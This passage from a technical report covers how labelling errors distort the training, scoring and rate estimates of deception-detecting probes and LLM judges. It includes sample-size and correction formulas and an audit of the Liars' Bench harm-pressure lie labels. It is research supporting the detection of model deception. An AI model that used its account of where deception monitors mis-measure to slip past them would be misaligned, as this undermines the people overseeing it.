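The reviewers should then work without seeing the first label or the probe's score. A reviewer who knows that a judge called an ambiguous answer deceptive will read it with suspicion, and the judge will look more accurate than it is. Seeing the probe's score would make the probe look too accurate in the same way. Blinding is harder when the labels come from the model's instructions, because the system prompt reveals the label. In a game like Jayabahu's, the researcher could show reviewers the secret bit and the model's answer but hide the instruction.

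The last step is to count. A random sample of 400 transcripts from the running example would contain about 80 lies, of which the labeller had caught about 64. The estimate of sensitivity is 64/80 = 0.80, with a 95% interval of

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 80) = 0.80 ± 0.09

The sample size under the square root is 80 rather than 400 because sensitivity is estimated only from the lies. The other 320 transcripts give a specificity of 0.90 ± 0.03.

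This formula is unreliable when counts are small. If reviewers found ten lies and the labeller had caught all ten, the formula would give 1.00 ± 0. Burstyn and Luta recommend a Beta distribution instead, a curve over the values from 0 to 1. For k correct labels out of N and no prior knowledge of the rate, its parameters are k + 1 and N − k + 1. Ten out of ten gives an interval from 0.72 to almost 1, and 64 out of 80 gives 0.70 to 0.87.

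The rarer the misbehaviour, the more transcripts must be checked to measure sensitivity. An interval of ±0.05 requires about 246 deceptive transcripts. Finding that many means checking about 1,230 random transcripts if a fifth are deceptive, and about 24,600 if 1% are.

### How to spend 400 checks

A researcher can draw the sample at random from all the examples, separately within each label, or separately within each true status. According to *Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020), this choice determines which error rates the researcher can validly estimate and how precisely. The table shows what 400 checks would give in the running example.

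| Transcripts checked | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 at random | 0.80 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.67 ± 0.09 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 200 with each label | 0.80 ± 0.10 (reweighted) | 0.90 ± 0.02 (reweighted) | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.95 ± 0.03 |
| 200 of each true status | 0.80 ± 0.06 | 0.90 ± 0.04 | needs the base rate | needs the base rate |
| 400 with a positive label | unknown | unknown | 0.67 ± 0.05 | unknown |

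Sampling by label gives PPV and NPV directly. Among 200 transcripts labelled deceptive, reviewers would find about 133 lies, and among 200 labelled honest, about 11. Calculating sensitivity requires weights, because positive labels make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full dataset. Each checked positive label represents 12 transcripts in the full dataset (2,400/200), and each checked negative label represents 38 (7,600/200). With those weights, the labeller caught 1,600 lies and missed 400, so sensitivity is 0.80 again. Without them, sensitivity would be overestimated at 133/144, or 0.92.

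The reweighted estimate of sensitivity is no more precise than the one from a random sample. It depends heavily on the 11 or so lies found among the negative labels. If the sample had happened to contain 8 or 14, the estimate would have been 0.84 or 0.75. If sensitivity is the main interest, most of the checks are better made on negative labels, where the missed lies are. About 340 of the 400 would be best here, for an interval of ±0.08. But for a difference-of-means probe, PPV and NPV matter more, because together they give the attenuation factor. The even split estimates that factor as 0.61 ± 0.07, compared with ±0.10 for the random sample.

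Sampling by true status would be the most efficient way to estimate sensitivity, but it requires knowing the true status in advance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting transcripts they wrote themselves, though planted lies may be easier to recognise than real ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose a pilot with about ten cases of each true status, then a formula that divides the remaining checks to estimate the true share of positives as precisely as possible. At the running example's error rates, the formula would assign about 277 of 400 checks to honest transcripts and 123 to deceptive ones.

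### When reviewers see only the flagged transcripts

A reviewer finds the most misbehaviour per hour by checking only positive labels. This gives a precise estimate of PPV but no information about missed lies. Sensitivity calculated from such a sample would be 100%, because every lie in it has a positive label.

Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias, and a milder form appears whenever flagged cases are overrepresented in the checked sample. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which an algorithm searches health records for a disease and flags 100 of 1,100 patients. Reviewers read the charts of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients and find the disease in 49 of the flagged patients and 3 of the unflagged ones. The unweighted sensitivity is 49/52, or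 0.94. But scaling the sample up to all 1,100 patients gives 98 cases among the flagged and 60 among the unflagged, so the proper estimate is 98/158, or 0.62.

Bhasin and colleagues give that estimate a 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.68, which is much too narrow. Their own interval for NPV runs from 0.838 to 0.979, so the algorithm could have missed anywhere from 21 to 162 patients, which would put sensitivity anywhere from 0.82 down to 0.38. Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate is still this uncertain because it depends on only three charts.

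A developer can use the probe to choose which labels to check, reviewing only transcripts where its score contradicts the label. This finds wrong labels quickly. But a probe that has learned the labeller's mistakes will agree with the wrong labels, so reviewers never see the most damaging errors. To catch these, the developer can also check a random sample of transcripts where the probe and the label agree, drawn at a known rate, and weight the results to account for that rate.

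### Borrowed error rates

These designs are all internal, meaning that the checked transcripts come from the dataset whose labels are in question. An external substudy uses error rates measured on other data, such as a judge's published accuracy on a benchmark. The tilt angles earlier in this report were calculated from external error rates, those of Eiras and colleagues' judges. *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, a paper on measurement error in medical records, describes it as plausible to apply estimates from a random internal sample to the rest of the study. Using external estimates requires an argument that the two datasets are alike.

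A judge's error rates measured on one source model's responses may not hold for another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models read two small models' reasoning on multiple-choice questions, with the final answer removed, and decide whether it led to the right answer. Fiedler then compared their decisions with the answer key. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large recognised 98.8% of the correct responses from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those from Gemma 3 12B. Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma, although the judge, prompt and subject were the same.

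Gemma's true accuracy was 77%, and the judge's raw verdicts gave an estimate of 70%. When Fiedler corrected the verdicts with error rates measured on Qwen, the estimate fell to 24%, which was much worse than making no correction. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model, with an interval for the difference, before reusing any rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't guarantee that the rates carry over, because a small sample can easily hide a real difference. The same caution applies to probe training sets that pool transcripts from several models, such as Hopkins and colleagues' set, which covers eight model families.

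### Which error rates carry over to deployment

Suppose a developer has good internal estimates and wants to use the same labeller on deployed traffic, where 1% of transcripts are deceptive instead of 20%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, PPV falls from 67% to about 7.5%, as in the earlier calculation, while NPV rises from 94.7% to 99.8%.

Lee and colleagues explain the difference by noting that the dataset determines how common each true status is, while the labeller determines how often each true status gets each label. If only the base rate changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In their simulations, estimates that used a fixed PPV and NPV became biased as soon as the base rate differed between the checked sample and the new data, while estimates that used sensitivity and specificity did not. However, the simulations held the labeller's behaviour constant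 by design, so they can't show that real judges behave this way.

A medical test's error rates often change from one population to another. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, point out that most diseases come in degrees and that tests make most of their errors near the borderline. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on how many borderline cases a population contains. In their hypothetical example, researchers evaluate a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and uninfected patients from an orthopaedic clinic. Sensitivity and specificity are both 97% in this evaluation, but 72% and 92% in the general population. If a tenth of a doctor's patients are infected, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the clinic figures and a 50% chance by the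 general-population figures.

Many probe datasets resemble the first evaluation, with blatant lies told on instruction and plain answers to simple questions. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* found that studies that recruit sick and healthy people separately overestimate accuracy more than studies with any other design flaw it examined. In a large sample of diagnostic studies, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that tests had higher sensitivity and lower specificity where the disease was more common. If labellers follow the same pattern, they will have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in deployment than on a training set full of lies.

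In the running example, this could happen if the labeller catches 95% of blatant lies and 65% of subtle ones. If half of the 2,000 lies are blatant and half are subtle, its overall sensitivity is 0.80. If nine in ten deployed lies are subtle, its sensitivity in deployment drops to 0.68, although it is exactly as good at catching each kind as before.

Specificity can shift in the same way. The labeller in the theatrical example wrongly flags 18% of honest theatrical transcripts and 2% of honest plain ones, and half of the honest transcripts in the training data are theatrical. If only 5% of honest transcripts in deployment are theatrical, specificity rises from 0.90 to 0.972. At a base rate of 1%, that raises PPV from 7.5% to about 22%. Both PPV figures come from the same substudy, but the higher one uses a separate error rate for each style. Separate rates are more likely to hold in deployment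 than an overall rate, because they don't depend on how common each style is. They still can't correct for a style that appears in deployment but wasn't checked in the substudy.

### Looking for errors that follow a feature

Separate error rates for different groups of transcripts also show whether errors are differential, as long as the transcripts being compared have the same true status. Style and topic are obvious ways to group them, and Fiedler's results are a good reason to group them by source model too.

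Judging by a similar problem in health records, transcript length may matter too, because a long transcript gives a judge more chances to find something suspicious. In *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024) found an odds ratio of 3.01 between asthma and recorded diabetes in young adults' health records, compared with 1.23 in a national telephone survey. People who see doctors often have more chances to receive both diagnoses, and adjusting for the number of visits lowered the ratio from the records to 1.42.

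A chi-squared test is enough to check whether label accuracy varies with one feature. To test several features at once, researchers can fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the label is right. In *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Elie and Coste (2008) did this for cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that age, study setting and infection with the human papillomavirus all affected sensitivity or specificity.

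The main limitation is sample size. In the theatrical example, 400 random checks would include about 160 honest transcripts of each style, which is plenty to reveal the difference in false positives. But they would include only about 40 lies of each style, so a difference in sensitivity would have to be about 25 percentage points to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. A substudy that finds no difference in sensitivity has usually not ruled one out. Testing many features also increases the risk of finding differences that aren't real. With ten independent features and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level.

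Because the probe's score summarises the activations, a labeller whose errors are nondifferential should mislabel honest transcripts equally often whether the score is high or low. The scores must come from a probe that was not trained on the transcripts being checked. With thousands of dimensions, a probe can partly memorise its training labels, so its scores would correlate even with random errors.

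Even with proper scores, this is a weak test. For the probe that tilts 16° towards theatrical style, the earlier assumptions imply that the labeller wrongly flags about 11.7% of the honest transcripts that score above their median and 8.3% of those below it. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 2,000 honest transcripts, whereas a comparison by style needs only a few dozen transcripts in each style. The score is most useful when nobody has any idea which feature the errors follow.

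### Using the uncertainty in the error rates

Correcting a result with separate error rates can mislead if the rates are treated as exact. Burstyn and Luta show this using the Danish study of night-shift work and breast cancer. Vestergaard and colleagues had treated their sensitivities and specificities for patients and controls as fixed values. Their corrected odds ratio was 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.16, which seems to rule out anything but a small effect.

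Burstyn and Luta replaced each fixed rate with a Beta distribution based on the counts. For the patients' sensitivity, 50 correct answers out of 58 became a Beta distribution with parameters 51 and 9, which puts sensitivity between about 0.75 and 0.93. A Bayesian analysis, which combines these distributions with the study's data, gave an odds ratio of 0.98, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.71. Probabilistic bias analysis, a simpler method that repeats the correction with random values drawn from the distributions, gave 1.00, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.31. The best estimate had barely changed, but the data were now compatible with anything from a large protective effect to a substantial increase in risk.

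Most of the extra width comes from allowing patients and controls to have different error rates, each estimated from its own small group. Pooling the groups would narrow the interval, but it would assume there is no recall bias, which the validation study was meant to examine. The choice can change the conclusion, as Nouri and colleagues found when they reanalysed a study of sudden infant death that had checked mothers' memories of taking antibiotics against medical records. With one method, the odds ratio was 1.66 if all mothers had the same error rates and 1.01 if the rates differed between the two groups. With another, it changed only from 1.26 to 1.31.

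The same reasoning applies to a probe's tilt. If 400 random checks on the theatrical example gave exactly the true rates, the gap between the styles' false-positive rates would be 16 percentage points, give or take about 6. The estimated tilt would be 16°, but any tilt from about 10° to 22° would fit the data, even with J and the base rate held fixed. A developer could reasonably conclude that the probe leans towards theatrical transcripts, but could not say precisely how far.

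### The audit of Liars' Bench

In 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute checked one part of the lie-detection benchmark Liars' Bench. In this part, Harm Pressure Choice, models answer multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. If a model answers correctly under several harmless phrasings but incorrectly when the question is framed as harmful, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie told to avoid helping. The label therefore depends on WMDP's answer key.

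The reference was a helpful-only model, one without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. It classified 20% of the WMDP questions as having the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% as ambiguous or having several correct answers, and 2% as having no correct answer. Cooney and colleagues checked some questions by hand, found a similarly high error rate, and suspect that roughly a third of WMDP is mislabelled.

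They then had a helpful-only model check the answer marked as correct in every example from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with that answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lying. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, PPV would be 0.66 and NPV 0.87. The attenuation factor would then be 0.53, so random errors at those rates would roughly halve a difference of means.

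But the audit doesn't establish those values, because the reference didn't test what the label describes. Whether a model has lied depends on what it believes. Suppose the key is wrong and Llama shares the mistake, so it gives the key's answer under harmless phrasings and a different one under pressure. Llama has then lied, and the label is right, even if the second answer happens to be true. The label can also be wrong when the key is correct, if Llama was guessing all along and the new phrasing only changed its guess. The true error rate among the examples labelled lying could therefore be lower or higher than 34%.

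The gap between 13% and 34% is more informative than either number, because it means that the odds of Llama changing its answer under pressure were about 3.4 times as high on disputed questions as on undisputed ones. One likely reason is that models have less confidence in their answers to ambiguous or wrongly keyed questions, and so change them more easily. If so, some of the changes that the benchmark labels as lying come from low confidence instead. But part of the gap may come from mistakes in the reference, because the helpful-only model probably also makes more mistakes on hard questions, where Llama is likely to waver. The spot checks make it unlikely that mistakes in the reference account for most of the problem, but they covered the questions, not the difference between the two labels, and Cooney and colleagues give no count for them.

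The labels were less doubtful in Wang and colleagues' own version of the dataset, which they had built from the same questions with a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The audit flagged only one of those labels as plainly wrong, and Cooney and colleagues judged that label correct. It flagged another 15 questions as possibly ambiguous. Perhaps a more knowledgeable model's answers match a wrong answer key less often. If so, requiring correct answers under harmless phrasings removes more of the bad questions.

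Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much the doubtful labels affect results that rely on them. Those results may include work outside the benchmark, since Hollinsworth and colleagues used two of its settings for the harm-pressure examples in their own dataset. A substudy could reduce this uncertainty at moderate cost. Subject experts would determine the correct answers for 200 examples with each label, without seeing the labels, and Llama would answer each question many more times under harmless phrasings to show whether it had a stable answer to lie about.

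## Scoring a probe against faulty labels and correcting the score

Label errors affect both a probe's training and its test score. Testing compares the probe's scores with labels, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes are really the labeller's. Errors unrelated to the activations make a good probe look worse than it is, while errors that the probe has learned to copy make it look better. The corrections for random errors are simple, but they require accurate error rates, and they inflate a probe's score even further if it shares the labeller's mistakes.

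### Random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5

AUROC is calculated from pairs of transcripts, one labelled deceptive and one labelled honest. If some labels are wrong, there are four kinds of pair. The shares of each kind below are for the running example, where PPV is 0.667 and NPV is 0.947.

| True status of the transcript labelled deceptive | True status of the transcript labelled honest | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
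|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Honest | PPV × NPV = 0.632 | true AUROC |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | PPV × (1 − NPV) = 0.035 | 0.5 |
| Honest | Honest | (1 − PPV) × NPV = 0.316 | 0.5 |
| Honest | Deceptive | (1 − PPV) × (1 − NPV) = 0.018 | 1 − true AUROC |

The middle rows are coin tosses because, with nondifferential errors, a mislabelled transcript scores like any other of its true status. In the last row both labels are wrong, and a good probe loses the point by being right. Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives

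measured AUROC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

The multiplier is the attenuation factor, 0.614 in the running example. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.5 + 0.614 × 0.45 = 0.78 against the faulty labels, and a perfect probe scores only 0.81. If 1% of the transcripts were deceptive instead of 20%, the factor would be 0.073 and the probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.53, barely above chance.

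*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for scores that predict whether a model's answer is wrong. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove the same relation for training that maximises AUROC directly. In both cases, random errors leave the ranking of probes unchanged on average, provided that PPV and NPV sum to more than 1. But the errors shrink the gaps between probes. Two probes with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93 would have measured AUROCs only 0.012 apart, and chance can easily reverse their order in a small test set. Comparisons between test sets are even less reliable, because a probe can measure 0.78 on one and 0.90 on another just because the second has better labels.

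Turning the formula round gives a correction:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (measured AUROC − 0.5) / (PPV + NPV − 1)

The corrected AUROC is only as accurate as the estimate of the factor. Checking 200 transcripts with each label gave a factor of 0.61 ± 0.07, so a measured AUROC of 0.78 could correspond to a true value anywhere from about 0.90 to 1. A developer with 400 randomly chosen, reviewed transcripts could instead compute the probe's AUROC on those alone. With about 80 lies and 320 honest transcripts, the margin of error is roughly ±0.03, and this estimate is valid whatever kind of error the labeller makes.

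The formula can also help detect problems. In the running example, it would correct a measured AUROC of 0.85 to 1.07, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. Chance could produce such a result in a small test set. In a large one, either the error rates are wrong or the probe has learned some of the labeller's mistakes.

### Thresholds set on mislabelled transcripts

At any given threshold, random errors mix the probe's recall with its false-positive rate:

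measured false-positive rate = NPV × true false-positive rate + (1 − NPV) × true recall

measured recall = PPV × true recall + (1 − PPV) × true false-positive rate

In the running example, 5.3% of the transcripts labelled honest are deceptive, and each one the probe catches counts as a false positive. If a developer raises the threshold until the measured false-positive rate is 1%, the probe can flag at most 0.01/0.053 = 19% of these mislabelled transcripts, even if it never flags an honest one. If the labelling errors are random, the mislabelled transcripts are representative of all deceptive ones, so the probe can catch at most about 19% of all deception.

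A realistic probe does slightly worse. Suppose that its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in each class and that its true AUROC is 0.95. It would catch 50% of the lies at a true false-positive rate of 1%, but only 18% at a measured rate of 1%, where its true rate is just 0.06%. Its measured recall would be even lower, at 12%, because a third of the transcripts labelled deceptive are honest and the probe correctly leaves nearly all of them unflagged.

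None of this damage is in the probe itself, since random errors leave only the threshold to find, as *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, also points out. The two equations above can be solved for the true rates:

true false-positive rate = [PPV × measured false-positive rate − (1 − NPV) × measured recall] / (PPV + NPV − 1)

true recall = [NPV × measured recall − (1 − PPV) × measured false-positive rate] / (PPV + NPV − 1)

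The formula for recall is fairly stable, but the one for the false-positive rate is unstable at strict thresholds because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers (0.0067 and 0.0063 for the probe above). If the developer estimated NPV at 0.94 instead of 0.947, the corrected false-positive rate would be negative.

### When the probe and the test labels share mistakes

The label errors discussed so far lowered the probe's score because it couldn't predict them, but label errors can also raise the score. If the labeller of the test set mistakes theatrical transcripts for deceptive ones, a probe that tends to flag theatrical transcripts gains points for matching the wrong labels.

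In the theatrical example, style has nothing to do with deception, so a probe that perfectly recognises style and nothing else has a true AUROC of 0.50. But 63.3% of the transcripts labelled deceptive are theatrical, compared with 45.8% of those labelled honest. Counting ties as half, the probe's measured AUROC is

0.5 + (0.633 − 0.458)/2 = 0.59

A more plausible probe detects deception but tilts 16° towards style, as a probe trained on this labeller's output would. The next table compares it with a probe that points straight at deception. As before, lies and honest answers are two standard deviations apart, and so are the two styles.

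| Probe | True AUROC | AUROC against random errors at the same overall rates | AUROC against the theatrical labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points straight at deception | 0.921 | 0.759 | 0.759 |
| Tilts 16° towards style | 0.905 | 0.749 | 0.772 |
| Detects only style | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.588 |

The tilted probe scores higher than the straight one on the theatrical labeller's labels, although it is worse at detecting deception. A developer who tried several probes and kept the one with the best test score would choose the wrong one, and a larger test set would make this mistake more likely.

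The correction for random errors makes things worse. It raises the style detector's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.64 and the tilted probe's from 0.772 to 0.94, above its true value of 0.905. The warning sign, a measured value above 0.81, is also absent for both. In the extreme case, a probe that reproduced all the labeller's verdicts would have a measured AUROC of 1 and false-positive rate of 0, while flagging 10% of honest transcripts.

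Santilli and colleagues found a real case in which the shared feature is the length of an answer. They tested eight ways of predicting whether a language model's answer is wrong, including probes, on four question-answering datasets and four models. The ranking of the eight changed when they changed only the method that labelled the answers right or wrong. Some labelling methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and a common version tends to mark long answers wrong. Some of the predictors' scores also rise with length. Answer length alone was a competitive predictor under labels of this kind, but it came last under labels from judge models, which agreed best with human labels on 450 answers.

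A second judge model is therefore a better choice than a biased rule, but it isn't necessarily neutral. One of the probes in that study was trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the test judges. Santilli and colleagues warn that this overlap could inflate the probe's score, though they expect the effect to be limited because the judge makes few errors. Using a different judge can instead lower the score too much. HarmBench's errors lean away from stories and LLaMA Guard's lean towards them, so a probe trained on one judge's labels and tested on the other's would rightly lose points for its own bias, but would also lose some because of the test judge's opposite bias. Where the biasing feature is known, scoring the probe separately within each style removes the problem, and the style detector then scores 0.50 in both styles.

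### Correcting a rate

Developers also use labellers to estimate how common a behaviour is, for instance how often a new model deceives its users. Here the probe itself may be the labeller. If π is the true share of deceptive transcripts, the observed share of positive labels is

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × π

and solving for π gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

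corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

In the running example, the correction turns the raw rate of 24% into the true rate, (0.24 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70 = 20%. The raw rate is too high because the 800 false positives outnumber the 400 missed lies. At these error rates, the two kinds of error cancel when a third of the transcripts are deceptive, and the raw rate is too low when more than a third are.

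A rate can therefore be exactly right even when many labels are wrong. If a third of the transcripts are deceptive, 13% of this labeller's labels are wrong and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.815 against them, but the raw rate needs no correction. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, used this property to choose a labeller for deciding whether titles recommended by a language model exist in a shop's or film database's catalogue. Six candidate methods had F1 scores (a common measure of accuracy) between 0.66 and 0.90, but on one catalogue their errors in the overall rate ranged from −42 to +53 percentage points. The chosen judge model made 24 mistakes in 201 titles, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so its overall rate was only 4 points off. This is a poor way to choose a labeller for training a probe, because wrong labels in both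 directions harm the probe even if they cancel in the total.

When the behaviour is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can greatly change the corrected estimate. If 1% of transcripts are deceptive, the running example's labeller flags 80% of that 1% and 10% of the other 99%, or 10.7% in all. With the correct specificity of 0.90, the corrected estimate is (0.107 − 0.100)/0.70 = 1%. If the developer instead puts specificity at 0.893, the estimate falls to zero, and at 0.907 it rises to about 2%.

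Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

where p is the observed rate, n the number of labelled transcripts, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of honest and deceptive transcripts that reviewers have checked. With 10,000 labelled transcripts, 320 checked honest ones and 80 checked lies, the 1% estimate has a 95% margin of ±4.7 percentage points. About 97% of the variance comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about specificity, so labelling another million transcripts would barely help.

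Getting the margin down to ±0.5 points would take about 28,000 checked honest transcripts, even with unlimited labels. A developer who skipped the labeller and counted the lies in a random sample would reach the same precision with about 1,500 checks. Lee and colleagues find that, for the same number of checks, the corrected rate beats counting when the labeller is accurate and the true rate is near one half. With the running example's labeller, the corrected rate never beats counting, and matches it only when 43% of transcripts are deceptive. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat counting. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

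### Corrected rates below zero

The formula can give a result below 0 or above 1. The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the estimated share of honest transcripts that the labeller flags.

Ravikumar corrected a judge's figures for four models that recommended films. The judge had found that between 0.6% and 2.7% of the recommended films did not exist in the catalogue. After correction, three of the four rates fell below zero, and Ravikumar went back to the raw ones. Ravikumar attributes this to reviewers having found only three films that were really missing, too few to estimate how reliably the judge recognises them. But the sign of the corrected rate depends on how often the judge declares existing films missing. The published figures imply that it did so for one of 40 existing films, or 2.5%, which is higher than three of the four raw rates. One mistake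 in 40 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 13%, so the correction had little chance of working.

The problem also occurs in vaccine research. *Bias correction methods for test-negative designs in the presence of misclassification* (Endo, Funk and Kucharski, 2020) presents corrections for studies that compare vaccination between patients who test positive for a disease and patients with similar symptoms who test negative. The correction inverts the table of test errors, which amounts to dividing by J, and the corrected number of patients in a group is occasionally negative. Setting it to zero makes the vaccine look either perfectly effective or infinitely harmful. Endo and colleagues suggest collecting more data or using a Bayesian analysis that allows only possible values and reports an interval.

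A developer who reports a negative deception rate as zero makes a similar mistake. The zero suggests that the model never deceives, when the data may be compatible with a rate of 5%. The interval is the informative part of the result, and the report should include its upper end.

### Using the reviewed transcripts directly

Rogan and Gladen's method uses the reviewed transcripts only to estimate the labeller's error rates. If the transcripts are a random sample of the data in question, they can also be used to estimate the true rate, and newer methods use them for both.

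Prediction-powered inference measures how much the labeller overstates the rate in the reviewed sample and subtracts that amount from the labeller's rate on the rest. In 400 randomly chosen transcripts from the running example, the labeller would flag about 96 and reviewers would find about 80 lies. The labeller overstates the rate by 4 points, so its 24% becomes 20%. A refined version, known as PPI++, starts from the reviewers' count instead:

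corrected rate = true rate in the reviewed sample + λ × (labeller's rate in the rest − labeller's rate in the reviewed sample)

If the reviewed sample contains unusually many positive labels, it probably also contains unusually many lies, and the second term corrects for this. With λ at 0 the method just counts lies, and with λ at 1 it is ordinary prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the value of λ that gives the smallest variance. When the unreviewed data are plentiful, this value is PPV + NPV − 1, the same attenuation factor as before.

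All of these estimates are unbiased or nearly so if the reviewed sample is random, even if the labeller's errors depend on a transcript's style, because the sample then contains the same mix of styles as the rest. The estimates differ a lot in precision. The table applies Chen and colleagues' variance formulas to the labeller in the running example, with 400 of 10,000 transcripts reviewed.

| Method | Margin if 20% are deceptive | Margin if 1% are deceptive |
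|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.7 points | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points | ±3.0 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±3.0 points | ±0.95 points |
| Counting lies in the reviewed sample only | ±3.9 points | ±0.98 points |

The second column is approximate, since the sample would contain only about four lies, but the Rogan-Gladen correction clearly does worse than ignoring the labeller in both cases. Ordinary prediction-powered inference does worse at 1%, because it gives full weight to labels that contain hardly any information about such a rare behaviour. PPI++ reduces their weight to 0.07, so it never does worse than ignoring the labeller, apart from small errors in estimating λ.

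Chen and colleagues prove that this order holds in general for large samples, and they also found it in real data. They took between 414 and 494 human votes on each of three pairs of chatbots and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. Both judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. With a tenth of the human votes as the reviewed sample, 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but almost any interval that wide would. Uncorrected intervals missed it every time in three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair.

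These methods take a yes or no from the labeller. Many judges, and all probes, produce a score, which contains more information. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small sample with trusted labels to fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the score. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall (isotonic regression), and it can also take the length of the response into account. They then average the curve's values over all the data. For a probe, the curve might convert a score of 3 into a 40% chance of deception, and the average of these chances would estimate the deception rate.

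They tested this on 4,961 prompts answered by five chatbot configurations. In 50 repetitions, 95% intervals based on the raw judge scores never contained the true value, whereas the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. When only 5% of the responses had trusted labels, about 90% of the remaining variance came from uncertainty about the curve, so adding trusted labels would again help far more than adding judge scores. Because the trusted labels came from GPT-5, the experiment shows that a cheap judge can stand in for an expensive one, but it doesn't show that either matches human judgment.

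### When the reviewed sample comes from other data

Reviewers often check transcripts from a training set, and the developer then applies the resulting correction to deployed traffic. Suppose 20% of the reviewed transcripts were deceptive but only 1% of the deployed ones are, and the labeller's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The labeller would then label 10.7% of the deployed transcripts as deceptive.

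| Method | Estimated rate (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 10.7% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 6.7% |
| PPI++ with the training set's best λ | 12.2% |
| Replacing each label by its PPV or 1 − NPV | 11.8% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.0% |

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 4 points by which the labeller overstated the rate in training, but in deployment the labeller overstates it by 9.7. PPI++ does worse than no correction, because it starts from the 20% rate in the reviewed sample and gives the labels too little weight to move far from it. Rogan-Gladen gets the right answer on average, and Fiedler shows why this makes it less precise. For PPI++ to stay unbiased when the true rate differs between the samples, the weight on the labels, λ, has to be 1/J, which is 1.43 here and makes the formula identical to Rogan-Gladen. A λ of 0.59 gives the narrowest interval when both samples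 come from the same data. Correcting for the change in the rate from 20% to 1% therefore also multiplies every chance fluctuation in the labels by 1.43. With 80 checked lies and 320 checked honest transcripts, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of 1% still has a margin of almost 5 points.

The advantage also depends on error rates staying the same, and the theatrical labeller's error rates change with the data. In the earlier deployment example, where few honest transcripts were theatrical, its specificity was 0.972, so it would flag 3.6% of transcripts instead of 10.7%. A correction that still uses 0.90 gives (0.036 − 0.100)/0.70, or about −9%. The result is negative because the correction uses the wrong specificity, not because the sample is small, so more checks on the training set would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

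Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. In Fiedler's test on biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. A mismatch in error rates causes an error proportional to 1/J, and J was close to zero for Gemma's answers. With separate error rates for each model, the first judge's interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, with reviewed answers from each model, got the direction right but put Gemma 13 to 15 points ahead. Fiedler ran it with both judges and two sizes of reviewed sample, and three of the four intervals missed the true difference.

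On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and the judges' J didn't differ significantly between them. The shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 6 to 9 points. Finding no significant difference in error rates may therefore not be enough to justify a shared correction when the quantity being measured is small, as deception rates usually are.

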